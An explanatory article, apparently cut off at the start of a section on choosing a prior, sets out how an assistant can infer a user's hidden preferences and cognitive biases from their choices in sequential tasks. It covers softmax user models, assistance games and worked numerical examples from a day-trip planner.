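# Inferring a User's Hidden Preferences from Their Choices in a Sequential Planning Task

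## The assistant's problem and the concepts needed to state it

Preference inference in sequential assistance means working out what a person, called the user, wants from their choices so far in a task, early enough to help with the rest. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and cognitive science have worked on versions of this problem. The user can recognize a good outcome but has not described it, and often could not. The assistant is the system that observes the user's choices, infers their preferences, and uses those inferences to help.

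*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) uses planning a day trip as an example. A city has 100 sights, each with a location, a visiting time, an admission cost and some of 20 possible topics. The user builds the trip by adding or removing one sight at a time. After every change, the software works out the shortest route through the chosen sights, and the finished trip has to fit into 12 hours. The user enjoys a sight more when its topics overlap with their interests, and weighs total enjoyment against total admission cost. The assistant is given the map, visiting times and prices, but not the user's interests or how much they mind paying. Suppose the user adds a maritime museum and then passes over an expensive aquarium two streets away. These choices give the assistant a little evidence about the user's interests and sensitivity to price, and it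 must decide whether that is enough to suggest the next sight.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process is the usual model for such a task. It consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the day trip, it is the set of sights currently on the list, so 100 available sights give 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰. An *action* is a choice available to the user in that state, such as adding or removing a sight. If the trip already runs past 12 hours, the user can only remove sights. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s.

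The *reward* is a number for how much one step is worth to the user. De Peuter and Kaski give every trip, finished or not, a value f(s; θ), and let the reward of a step be the change in that value:

R(s, a, s′; θ) = f(s′; θ) − f(s; θ)

Over a session, these rewards sum to the value of the final trip minus the value of the empty one. The preference parameters θ are the hidden quantities that determine how much the user values each outcome. Here they are the user's topic interests and tolerance for high prices, but they need not be numbers. In the building game used in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), θ is an entire target house, block by block. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), θ is an ordinary-language description of the user's intent.

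Reward covers one step. The *action value*, written Q, covers that step and everything after it:

Q(s, a; θ) = E[ R(s, a, s′; θ) + γ · max_b Q(s′, b; θ) ]

E is the average over the states that might follow, b ranges over the actions available next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The formula is recursive because the value of acting now depends on the value of acting next. Taking the "max" assumes that the user acts optimally from then on. If the user acts less well later, the same first step has a different Q, so an action value is defined only for a given way of continuing.

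### From a choice to a probability

Before seeing any choice, the assistant holds a *prior*, P(θ), which assigns a probability to each possible value of θ. It also needs a *user model*, a rule P(a | s, θ) for how likely a user with preferences θ would be to take action a in state s. When the user actually takes a, that number becomes the *likelihood* of the choice under θ. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the probabilities of the values of θ after the choice:

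P(θ | s, a) = P(a | s, θ) · P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | s, θ′) · P(θ′)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. For the next choice the assistant repeats the step, with the old posterior as the new prior. After t choices the posterior is therefore proportional to the prior multiplied by all t likelihoods:

P(θ | choices 1 to t) ∝ P(θ) · P(a₁ | s₁, θ) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this multiplication by assuming that the person follows a stationary policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state, regardless of earlier actions and observations. A traveller who discovers halfway through planning that she is tired of museums violates that assumption.

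What remains is the user model, and nearly all the work in this field starts from the *softmax choice rule*:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b; θ))

Better actions are more likely, but no action is impossible. The sum runs over the option set, the alternatives from which the assistant assumes the user was choosing. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely and choices carry no information about θ. As β grows without limit, the user always picks a best option, and picks evenly among them if several tie. With only two options the rule reduces to

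P(a₁ | s, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Q(s, a₁; θ) − Q(s, a₂; θ)]))

so only the gap between the two values matters.

Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator as a constant, Z, whereas Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it out as the sum over actions. That sum changes with θ, so an assistant that treated it as the same number for every θ would generally compute a different posterior.

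Why this rule and not another? Part of the answer is habit, since psychologists and engineers have both found it workable. There is also a derivation, which Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, set out. Suppose the user has default tendencies q(a), and that departing from them takes mental effort. The user then settles on choice probabilities p that maximise

Σ_a p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ q)

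where U(a) is the usefulness of an action and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved away from q. The solution is p(a) ∝ q(a) · exp(β · U(a)). If the defaults favour no option and U is the action value, this is exactly the softmax rule, and β measures how much effort the user is willing to spend. The derivation gives the rule a rationale. Whether real people choose this way is an empirical matter that the algebra can't settle.

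In a softmax model, the user errs most often when two options are close in value, and an error is as likely to favour parks as museums. People also make systematic errors, which consistently favour some choices over others. De Peuter and Kaski give the example of a user with an anchoring bias, who refuses to consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from the current route, however attractive it is. *Bias parameters*, ψ, describe these systematic errors, and including them makes the user model P(a | s, θ, ψ).

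### Reading a choice through a plan

If the user made only one choice, the assistant could use immediate enjoyment in the softmax rule instead of action values. This doesn't work in a task with many steps. Suppose five hours remain and, for a certain value of θ, a science museum is worth 6 units and would take all five hours. A small gallery is worth 4 and takes half that time, which leaves room for a second gallery next door, also worth 4. The user adds the first gallery.

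Judged by immediate reward, the gallery is the wrong choice for a user with this θ, 4 against 6. With β = 1 and only these two options, the softmax rule gives it a probability of about 0.12. Judged by action value with no discounting, the gallery is the better choice, 8 against 6, and its probability is about 0.88. The user is then right to leave out the science museum, even though it may be their favorite sight in the city. The shortcut would therefore lead the assistant to treat the choice as evidence against the preferences that produced it.

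The assistant therefore has to reason about how the user plans to infer what they prefer. It has to consider the user's own plan, which may be worse than the best one. De Peuter and Kaski account for this by computing their simulated user's action values on a separate version of the task that represents how the user sees it. In that version, the user estimates by eye how each addition will change the route, while the software calculates the true shortest route. An assistant that ignored this difference could conclude that the user dislikes a sight when they had only misjudged the walking distance to it.

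Some choices give the assistant no information about the user's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes an example in which a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. The person does not care where the shape stands or which way it faces, and both shapes need a first block. Placing that block is the only sensible opening move under either goal, so its likelihood is the same for both and the posterior equals the prior.

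A user's earlier choices can remain informative after the current state no longer shows them. Two users may arrive at identical trips, one directly and the other after adding an expensive observation tower and then removing it. Their histories support different conclusions about their attitudes to price. The assistant's decisions therefore have to depend on the whole sequence of states and actions, or on a posterior that summarises it.

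### Acting, advising and asking

An assistant can use its posterior in several ways, and they differ in who changes the trip and in what a mistake costs.

When the assistant *acts directly*, it adds or removes a sight itself. This saves the user the most effort, but a wrong guess goes straight into the plan. De Peuter and Kaski point out that an assistant that decides for the user must be more cautious than one that only recommends, because it can't count on the user to stop a bad decision.

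When the assistant *advises*, it recommends a sight and the user decides. The recommendation affects the trip only through the user's response, so the assistant has to predict that response:

P(s′ | s, advice, θ, ψ) = Σ_a P(a | s, advice, θ, ψ) · T(s′ | s, a)

In De Peuter and Kaski's version, the user first thinks of an action and then decides whether to switch to the recommended one, making a softmax choice at both stages. Bad advice does little harm as long as the user recognises it as bad, but some biases could lead a person to accept it. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a user may also turn down a good proposal because it is too much work to evaluate, as a programmer might with a sweeping rewrite of a codebase. A rejection can therefore reflect either the user's preferences or the effort of checking. Acceptance and rejection both change the posterior, so the assistant learns from the response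 to every proposal.

*Asking* does not change the trip. It helps only by updating the posterior, and it takes the user's time. If the assistant shows two complete trips and asks which is better, the same softmax rule, applied to the trips' values f, gives the likelihood of the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when the user reads questions, writes answers or receives the wrong kind of help. They also let the user correct the assistant after it acts. When corrections take little effort, acting can provide much the same information as asking.

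The assistant may also do nothing for a turn and watch. This is often sensible, because a user working on the task provides evidence of their preferences without being asked.

### The general form of an assistance game

Acting, advising, asking and waiting all fit into one formal object, the *assistance game*. Laidlaw and colleagues state it compactly. There is a set of states, one set of actions for the user and another for the assistant, a set Θ of possible preference parameters, a transition function that depends on both players' actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a starting distribution. Play goes like this:

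1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from the starting distribution. The user learns θ and the assistant does not.
2. The user and the assistant each choose an action. In some versions they move at the same time, in others they take turns.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᵁ, aᴬ; θ), where aᵁ is the user's action and aᴬ the assistant's.
4. The state changes, both players see the new state and each other's actions, and play returns to the second step.

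A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The user's policy πᵁ can depend on the state and θ, whereas the assistant's policy πᴬ can depend only on the history it has observed. Together they aim to maximise

J(πᵁ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜᵁ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

"Receive" is a slightly misleading word for the assistant, which is scored by the user's reward function but cannot observe θ. This gives the assistant a reason to learn θ, so designers don't have to program curiosity as a separate aim.

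In practice, most designers fix πᵁ in advance, usually as a softmax rule. The game then becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which θ is the part of the state that the assistant cannot see. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state that a solution is optimal assistance *with respect to the user model*. If real users behave differently, the optimality does not carry over to them.

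### Where the idea came from

The inference half of the problem goes back to Stuart Russell, who in 1998 posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to determine the reward function that someone's behaviour is optimising, given a record of that behaviour and a model of the environment. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms that returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir objected that behaviour rarely identifies just one. In their small example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads either back to the same state or to one of two others. The expert may value the state itself or one of the places it leads to, and the observed behaviour is consistent with each explanation. They instead used the method described above, which combines a prior over reward functions with a softmax likelihood based on action values to produce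 a posterior. The observer no longer had to assume an infallible expert or have a complete description of the expert's policy. But it still only watched the expert, and if it acted at all, it did so afterwards and on its own.

At the same conference in 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented a model in which the observer helps while the task is still going on. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014) gives the full account. Earlier assistants had used probabilities for narrower purposes. One estimated whether a spreadsheet user needed help. Another, called COACH, prompted people with dementia through washing their hands, so the goal was known and the hidden quantity was how responsive the person was. Fern and colleagues made the goal itself the hidden quantity. In their hidden-goal Markov decision process, the user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a folder to open or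 a dish to cook. The user and assistant then take turns, and the assistant can normally choose to do nothing. Fern and colleagues also distinguished assistance from imitation, since a good secretary learns the boss's habits in order to be useful without becoming a copy of the boss. They tested the model with human participants.

Their user, though, is part of the environment and doesn't know about the assistant or what it has inferred. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the user a second player, who may choose an action partly to teach the assistant. Its parameter θ can describe any reward function in the chosen family, with a hidden goal as a special case. The paper also clarifies that the assistant should help satisfy an inferred preference, not adopt it. For example, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning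 should fetch the coffee, not start wanting it for itself.

Their office-supplies example shows how teaching can change a person's best choice. A person makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02, rather than one of each, for 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of both, worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person working alone would do so only at θ = 1/2. What the assistant should infer about θ from the same action therefore depends on whether it takes the user to be teaching or acting as if alone.

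Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single POMDP, and that at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's posterior. The assistant can therefore discard the raw history once it has updated the posterior correctly. Both this model and the hidden-goal model are now commonly called "assistance games". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the framework to repeated encounters in which both players learn their policies.

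Both older models assume that the assistant knows the user's biases and everything else about how the user chooses, except the reward function. De Peuter and Kaski dropped that assumption. Their assistant puts a prior on both θ and ψ and updates the two together. When the user turns down a sight across the river, the posterior can then give weight both to dislike of the sight and to reluctance to stray from the route.

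## How each observed choice changes the posterior

In a small version of the day trip, we can calculate the whole update by hand, from action values to choice probabilities to the posterior.

### Two choices, worked through

Suppose the assistant considers only three kinds of user: an art lover, a park lover and a saver, who wants to spend as little as possible. It starts with a prior of 1/3 on each and assumes β = 1. The user is about to add a gallery, a garden or a market. The saver likes the garden and the market equally, since neither charges admission.

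| If the user is | Action values (gallery, garden, market) | Choice probabilities (gallery, garden, market) |
|---|---|---|
| an art lover | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| a park lover | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 |
| a saver | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |

In a real task, computing the action values is most of the work, because each value of θ requires solving a separate planning problem. The designer also has to decide how the user expects to act after the current step. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the value of the best possible continuation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assume the user expects to keep making imperfect softmax choices, which gives the same first step a somewhat lower value.

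The softmax rule turns the values into probabilities. For an art lover, the probability of choosing the garden is exp(0) / (exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(0)), or 1/9.39, which is about 0.11.

Now the user adds the garden. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of that choice gives 0.036 for the art lover, 0.262 for the park lover and 0.141 for the saver. Dividing each by their sum, 0.439, gives a posterior of about 0.08, 0.60 and 0.32.

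The total is the probability that the assistant gave to the garden before seeing the choice, averaged over its beliefs. A hypothesis becomes more probable only if it gave the choice a higher probability than that average. The saver hypothesis gave the garden 0.42, almost exactly the average, so its probability hardly changes.

Next, in another part of the city, the user faces a similar gallery, garden and free market, with the same action values, and adds the market. The posterior from the first choice is now the prior. The assistant had given the market a probability of 0.21. Under the saver hypothesis it was 0.42, so the probability of that hypothesis doubles, while the probability of the park lover hypothesis halves. The posterior is now about 0.04, 0.31 and 0.65. The result would be the same if the user had added the market first and the garden second, because multiplication doesn't depend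 on order.

After choosing one garden and one market, the user is more likely to be a saver than a park lover. Both choices are ordinary for a saver, but a park lover would choose the market only by mistake.

### How β sets the weight of a choice

The size of that mistake depends on β, the user's assumed reliability. Here is the posterior after the same two choices for different values of β, with probabilities listed in the order art lover, park lover, saver.

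| Assumed β | After the garden | After the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.18, 0.49, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.39, 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.08, 0.60, 0.32 | 0.04, 0.31, 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.66, 0.32 | under 0.01, 0.07, 0.93 |
| no errors at all | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 0, 1 |

The user did the same thing in every row. Brown and colleagues describe this parameter as the confidence "we" have in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. This description is apt because the parameter is the assistant's assumption, and the user's real reliability may be quite different. The last row is dangerous because once a hypothesis has probability zero, no later choice can raise it. If this user went on to add a gallery, all three hypotheses would be at zero and the update would be undefined.

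Doubling all the values in the example has the same effect as doubling β, so an assistant that infers both must fix the scale. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this by making the sizes of the main preference weights sum to one.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that if the assistant must guess β, it should guess low. They prove that when the user makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the user's true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if the user prefers the park but picked the market by mistake, the likelihood of that choice under their true preferences is 0.11 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 2. Overestimating β also did more damage than underestimating it in their simulations.

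They also state that if the user never errs, the true preferences have the highest likelihood whatever β the assistant assumes, but this requires a further condition. A saver who adds the garden has made no error, yet that choice is more likely under the park lover hypothesis at every β above zero. The proof wrongly treats the softmax denominator as the same for every reward function. The case for guessing a low β therefore rests on the exponential penalty and the simulations. However, a low guess makes the assistant learn more slowly from a reliable user.

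β need not be the same for every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the comparisons train a reward function. It proposes a lower β wherever a cognitive bias has probably distorted the judgement. In the trip, the assistant might keep β = 1 for the garden but use 0.25 for the market because the user chose it in a hurry. The posterior would then be about 0.07, 0.54 and 0.38, with the park lover still ahead. This reduces the weight of a suspect choice but leaves its direction alone, and with a systematic bias the direction may be the problem.

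### When errors are taken for preferences

Suppose the user loves art and has the anchoring bias from De Peuter and Kaski's day trip, and every available gallery is too far from the current route for them to consider. They have no preference between the garden and the market, so they pick one at random.

An assistant that does not account for anchoring sees a user repeatedly pass over galleries. After the user chooses one garden and one market, it assigns the user's true preferences a probability of 0.04, down from 1/3. After two of each, that probability falls to 0.003, and the assistant is more than 80 per cent sure that the user is a saver. More observations make it more confident in this wrong conclusion. Lowering β would slow this down but not reverse it.

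The arithmetic is correct, and by Bayes' theorem, anyone who accepts the prior and the user model, and has seen these choices, must accept this posterior. The theorem guarantees that these beliefs are coherent, but not that people choose the way the user model assumes. A proof about the update cannot establish that, because the user model is one of its premises.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong assumption about how users choose can harm inference. They simulated biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, each by changing one part of the equation that defines action values. They used simulated users because their true preferences are known, whereas learning real people's preferences by asking them requires assumptions about their answers. They scored inference by log loss, the average of −log P(θ* | choices), where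 θ* is the user's true preferences and lower is better. When the assistant treated a systematically biased user as merely noisy, its score could be worse than if it had kept its prior. The anchored art lover is an example, with the loss rising from 1.1 under the prior to 3.2 after two choices.

In one multi-step example, a simulated person on a small grid walks to a nearby reward, although a larger one is farther away. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so never considers the larger reward. A softmax assistant assumes the person weighed both, and infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the other.

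*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification of the user model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) agrees that this can happen, and constructs small, adversarially chosen biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the user model, so improving the model lowers the bound on the reward error. The remaining disagreement is about which case real users resemble, and settling it requires data on real users.

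In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, the assistant did much better than the softmax default when it assumed the right type of user bias, even if it had the strength wrong. For short-sighted users, it was enough to assume some form of short-sightedness, even the wrong one.

A user's bias can make their preferences easier to infer, but only if the assistant models the bias correctly. In one driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned three steps ahead either merged or tried to overtake, depending on how much they cared about speed. With four possible sets of preferences, a uniform guess has a log loss of 1.39. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced the loss only to 1.38, while watching the one who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.69.

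The assistant could instead keep the softmax rule and fit β to the user's behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated biased users, estimating β from choices made under known reward functions and then using it to infer an unknown one. Compared with assuming β = 1, fitting β helped with short-sighted users and with users who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting helped, an assistant with the true model of the bias often did much better. A single β can represent how reliably a user makes the best choice, but not the direction in which they depart from it.

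### Inferring preferences and biases together

The alternative is to put the bias into the hypothesis. Each hypothesis is now a pair, one value of θ with one value of the bias parameters ψ, and the update has the same form as before:

P(θ, ψ | choices) ∝ P(θ) · P(ψ) · P(a₁ | s₁, θ, ψ) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ, θ, ψ)

To find out what the user wants, the assistant then adds up the probabilities of all pairs with the same θ.

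The user is again the anchored art lover, and the assistant starts with a probability of 1/2 that the user is anchored. There are now six hypotheses. If the user is anchored, the gallery is not an option, and the softmax rule applies only to the garden and the market. An anchored art lover or saver chooses each with probability 0.5, while an anchored park lover chooses the garden with probability 0.88.

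After one garden and one market, the probability that the user is an art lover is 0.30 instead of 0.04. After two of each, it is 0.36 instead of 0.003. The saver is still the most likely type, at 0.54, and more choices of this kind won't tell the two apart, because an anchored saver and an anchored art lover behave identically when no gallery is nearby. But the assistant hasn't ruled out the art lover, which is the correct type, and one gallery close to the route could distinguish the two.

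The two groups of parameters were independent in the prior, but they also become linked. After the user chooses the first garden, an art lover is 82 per cent likely to be anchored and a park lover only 53 per cent, because an art lover is less likely to choose a garden without being anchored.

Evans and colleagues worked out this inference for people who hold false beliefs or change their minds as a temptation gets closer. They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + k·d. With k = 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. A month ahead, the order reverses, with $100 in 30 days worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days worth 3.44. A person who discounts like this plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the smaller one when the day comes.

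In a task with many steps, it matters whether the person sees this coming. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an action at delay d is

Q_d(s, a; θ, ψ) = U(s, a; θ) / (1 + k·d) + E[ Q_{d+1}(s′, a′; θ, ψ) ]

where U is the immediate worth of the action and a′ is the action that the person expects to take next. A *naive* person predicts a′ using the discounted values that they have now. A *sophisticated* person predicts it correctly, knowing that the delay will have shrunk to zero by the time they choose. The bias parameters ψ include k, which of these two types the person is (if they discount at all), and what they believe about the world.

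Their example is a walk to lunch. One branch of a donut chain is near the start, and another is on the direct road to a vegetarian café. Alice sets off toward the café but goes into the second branch on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, the first branch was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Under a softmax model, her choice can only be a large error. The joint model allows another explanation, which is that Alice is naive and values the café more than the donuts, but not enough to resist them at close range. Beth takes a longer road that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café. She may be sophisticated, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that road without knowing it was closed, in which case the café was her second choice.

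In one case, the same person eats donuts on two days out of three and goes to the café once, by the long road. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, while a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The 0.59 rises if very noisy choosers are given less prior probability.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the café. This is evidence that the model's inferences roughly match people's, but weaker evidence that they are correct, since the walker was invented and had no real preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues also describe a smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette. A model that predicts the next cigarette perfectly may still be wrong about the smoker's values, so predictive accuracy alone is not a sufficient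 test of preference inference.

Later models allow more kinds of departure at once. Abels and colleagues use this user model:

P(a | s, θ, ψ) = (1 − ε) · [ (1 − ω) · p_full(a | s) + ω · p_one(a | s) ] + ε / n

With probability ε, the user picks at random among the n available actions. Otherwise, the user looks only one step ahead with probability ω (p_one) and considers the whole remaining task with probability 1 − ω (p_full). Both p_one and p_full are softmax rules with a bonus, b, for repeating the previous action, and p_full also discounts later rewards by a factor δ. β is counted among the bias parameters, so ψ = (β, δ, ω, b, ε). The "users" are language models playing games in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common good. A small contribution may mean that the player cares little about the others, didn't think past the current round, or discounts the future. The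 posterior divides probability among these explanations, and the uncertainty about ψ carries over into the estimate of θ.

ψ can also describe a person's memory. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user who forgets or misremembers earlier observations, forms beliefs from what is left, and then acts sensibly on those beliefs. Someone looking for a lost phone may search several absurd places for this reason. The assistant sees the actions but not the memories. For each candidate memory limit it therefore simulates what the user might now remember, works out what a user with those memories would believe, and asks how likely the observed action would be. In a simulated maze it recovered the memory limit in fewer than 100 steps. The assistant knew how the maze worked and what form the forgetting took, and had only to find how severe it was.

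De Peuter and Kaski also used the day trip to test whether joint inference helps. About half of their simulated users had the anchoring bias. They compared an assistant that inferred whether the user had it with one that assumed everybody did and one that assumed nobody did. After 11 interactions, users whose assistant inferred the bias had significantly better trips than either of the other groups. Before that, inferring the bias made little difference, because attractive sights close to the route were still available and an unanchored user would have wanted those too. The inferring assistant's list of possible biases always included the true one, which a designer can't count on with people. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some biases can't be inferred from observation alone, because certain biased users act exactly like unbiased users in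 a different environment.

### Reading a choice made after advice

So far the user has chosen unprompted. Once the assistant starts recommending sights, the likelihood has to account for the recommendation, because people accept suggestions they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

In De Peuter and Kaski's two-stage user model, the user thinks of an action a with softmax probability p₁(a), and switches from it to the recommended action a′ with probability

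p(a → a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · [Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

The second stage has its own rationality parameter, β₂, since choosing between two sights is easier than choosing among a hundred. The user can end up with the recommended action in two ways, by thinking of it first or by switching to it:

P(a′ | advice a′) = p₁(a′) + Σ_{a ≠ a′} p₁(a) · p(a → a′)

To end up with any other action, the user must think of it and then decline to switch.

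In this example, the assistant recommends the garden, and the three original hypotheses have equal priors, with β = 1 at both stages. An art lover accepts with probability 0.25, a park lover with probability 0.97 and a saver with probability 0.75. If the user accepts, the posterior is therefore 0.13 for art lover, 0.49 for park lover and 0.38 for saver. The posterior for park lover was 0.60 when the user chose the garden unprompted. Accepting a suggestion is weaker evidence because a saver who had been thinking of the market would often accept the garden instead.

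A choice can be stronger evidence of a user's preferences when they make it after being recommended something else. If the user adds the market unprompted as their first choice, the probability that they are a park lover falls from 0.33 to 0.17. If they add it just after the assistant has recommended the garden, that probability falls to 0.05, because a park lover who had overlooked the garden would probably have switched to it.

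An assistant that recorded accepted suggestions as spontaneous choices would overestimate the evidence for its guesses every time. For example, if it suspected that a user loved parks, it would recommend gardens and then count each polite acceptance as if the user had chosen the garden unprompted.

### The assistant's own actions are not evidence

This mistake can be worse when the assistant is able to change the trip. Suppose it adds a garden on its own initiative and then runs the usual update on the new trip. The probability that the user is a park lover rises from 0.33 to 0.60, although the user has done nothing. After three such gardens, it is 0.86.

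No one would program this deliberately, but it follows naturally from some good user models. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe an assistant called CLIPS that helps a person fetch gems from behind locked doors. In their user model, the person works out a joint plan for both of them and expects the assistant to do its share. The model therefore gives a probability to each *pair* of actions, the user's aᵁ and the assistant's aᴬ, and it is tempting to multiply by the probability of the whole pair:

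P(θ) · Πₜ P(aₜᵁ, aₜᴬ | sₜ, θ)

This formula is correct for an outside observer watching two people who both know the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperation also used it for a participant, where it leads to wrong inferences. If the goal required the assistant's help, a joint plan would probably have had the assistant moving by now, so an assistant that hasn't moved yet treats its own idleness as evidence that the user doesn't need it. As an invented example, suppose the joint plan has the assistant stand still with probability 0.2 on each turn if the user needs a door opened, and 0.9 if not. Three idle turns lower the probability that the user needs help from 0.5 to about 0.01, which gives the assistant more reason to keep standing still.

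The correct update keeps only the user's part:

P(θ | s₁…sₜ, a₁ᵁ…aₜᵁ, do(a₁ᴬ…aₜᴬ)) ∝ P(θ) · Πₜ P(aₜᵁ | sₜ, θ)

The *do* notation comes from the theory of causation and marks something that an agent brought about by intervening rather than something it observed. It removes the link between the action and its usual causes. CLIPS also treats the user's instructions, such as a request for a red key, as evidence, and multiplies in the probability that a person with that goal and plan would have said those words.

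*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives the general argument with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can conclude that the prize is there. A machine trained to imitate the expert, but without information about the prize's location, picks box 1 at random. If it updates on its own pick as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2. The machine should instead treat its pick as an intervention, because the pick, unlike the expert's, didn't depend on where the prize was. The probability then stays at 1/2 until the box is open.

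The same argument works without the *do* operator. The assistant's policy depends only on the history, so the probability that it would add a garden is the same whether the user is an art lover, a park lover or a saver. That probability therefore cancels when the posterior is rescaled. The error comes from treating the assistant's actions as if they came from the user's joint plan, when the assistant chose them by a different rule.

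The assistant can still learn from how the user responds to its actions. If it adds a garden and the user removes it, the removal is a user choice and updates the posterior like any other. If the user leaves the garden in, that is also evidence, though weak if the user may not have noticed it. To tell these cases apart, the assistant needs a record of who made each change to the trip, because the finished list of sights doesn't show this.

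## What the prior decides and what choices cannot reveal

Until the user makes a choice, the assistant can rely only on its prior. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), which proposes using language models to supply priors for new users, calls this a cold start. The prior loses influence as choices accumulate, but a short task can end before the choices outweigh it.

### How many choices it takes to overturn a prior

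To compare two hypotheses, the assistant can work with odds. Each choice multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the choice under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(odds after t choices) = log(prior odds) + Σᵢ log[ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ₁) / P(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ₂) ]

Suppose the user loves parks, but the assistant starts with odds of 1 to 99 on that, so it is 99 per cent sure that the user is a saver. Each choice the user makes is twice as likely for a park lover as for a saver. After six choices the odds are 64 to 99. The seventh makes them 128 to 99, so the assistant now thinks the user is more likely to be a park lover. It needs eleven choices to be 95 per cent sure of this, but would have needed only five if it had started from even odds.

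So in a ten-step task, the assistant gives help based on the wrong hypothesis until only three steps are left. Seven choices are enough only if every one points the right way. Suppose instead that each choice is between two sights, and that a park lover picks the greener one with probability 2/3 and a saver with probability 1/3. The odds that the user is a park lover double when they pick the greener sight and halve when they don't. The assistant then needs 21 choices on average to favor the right hypothesis for a park lover, which is more than a twenty-step task allows. If each choice is only 1.2 times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the wrong one, the assistant needs 26 choices even when they all point the right way.

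A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, like those that the error-free user model ruled out. Designers usually assign a zero by accident, when they leave a hypothesis off the list. An assistant whose list contains only art lovers, park lovers and savers gives zero probability to a user who wants to stay near the river. Its posterior still sums to one, so it may become confident in whichever of the three types fits this user best, even if none fits well. Including the missing hypothesis with a tiny prior avoids this in theory but may not help in practice. If each step doubles its odds, a hypothesis that starts at one in a million needs about twenty steps to become the most probable, so the assistant would reach the right answer only at the end of a twenty-step trip.

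### Choosing a prior

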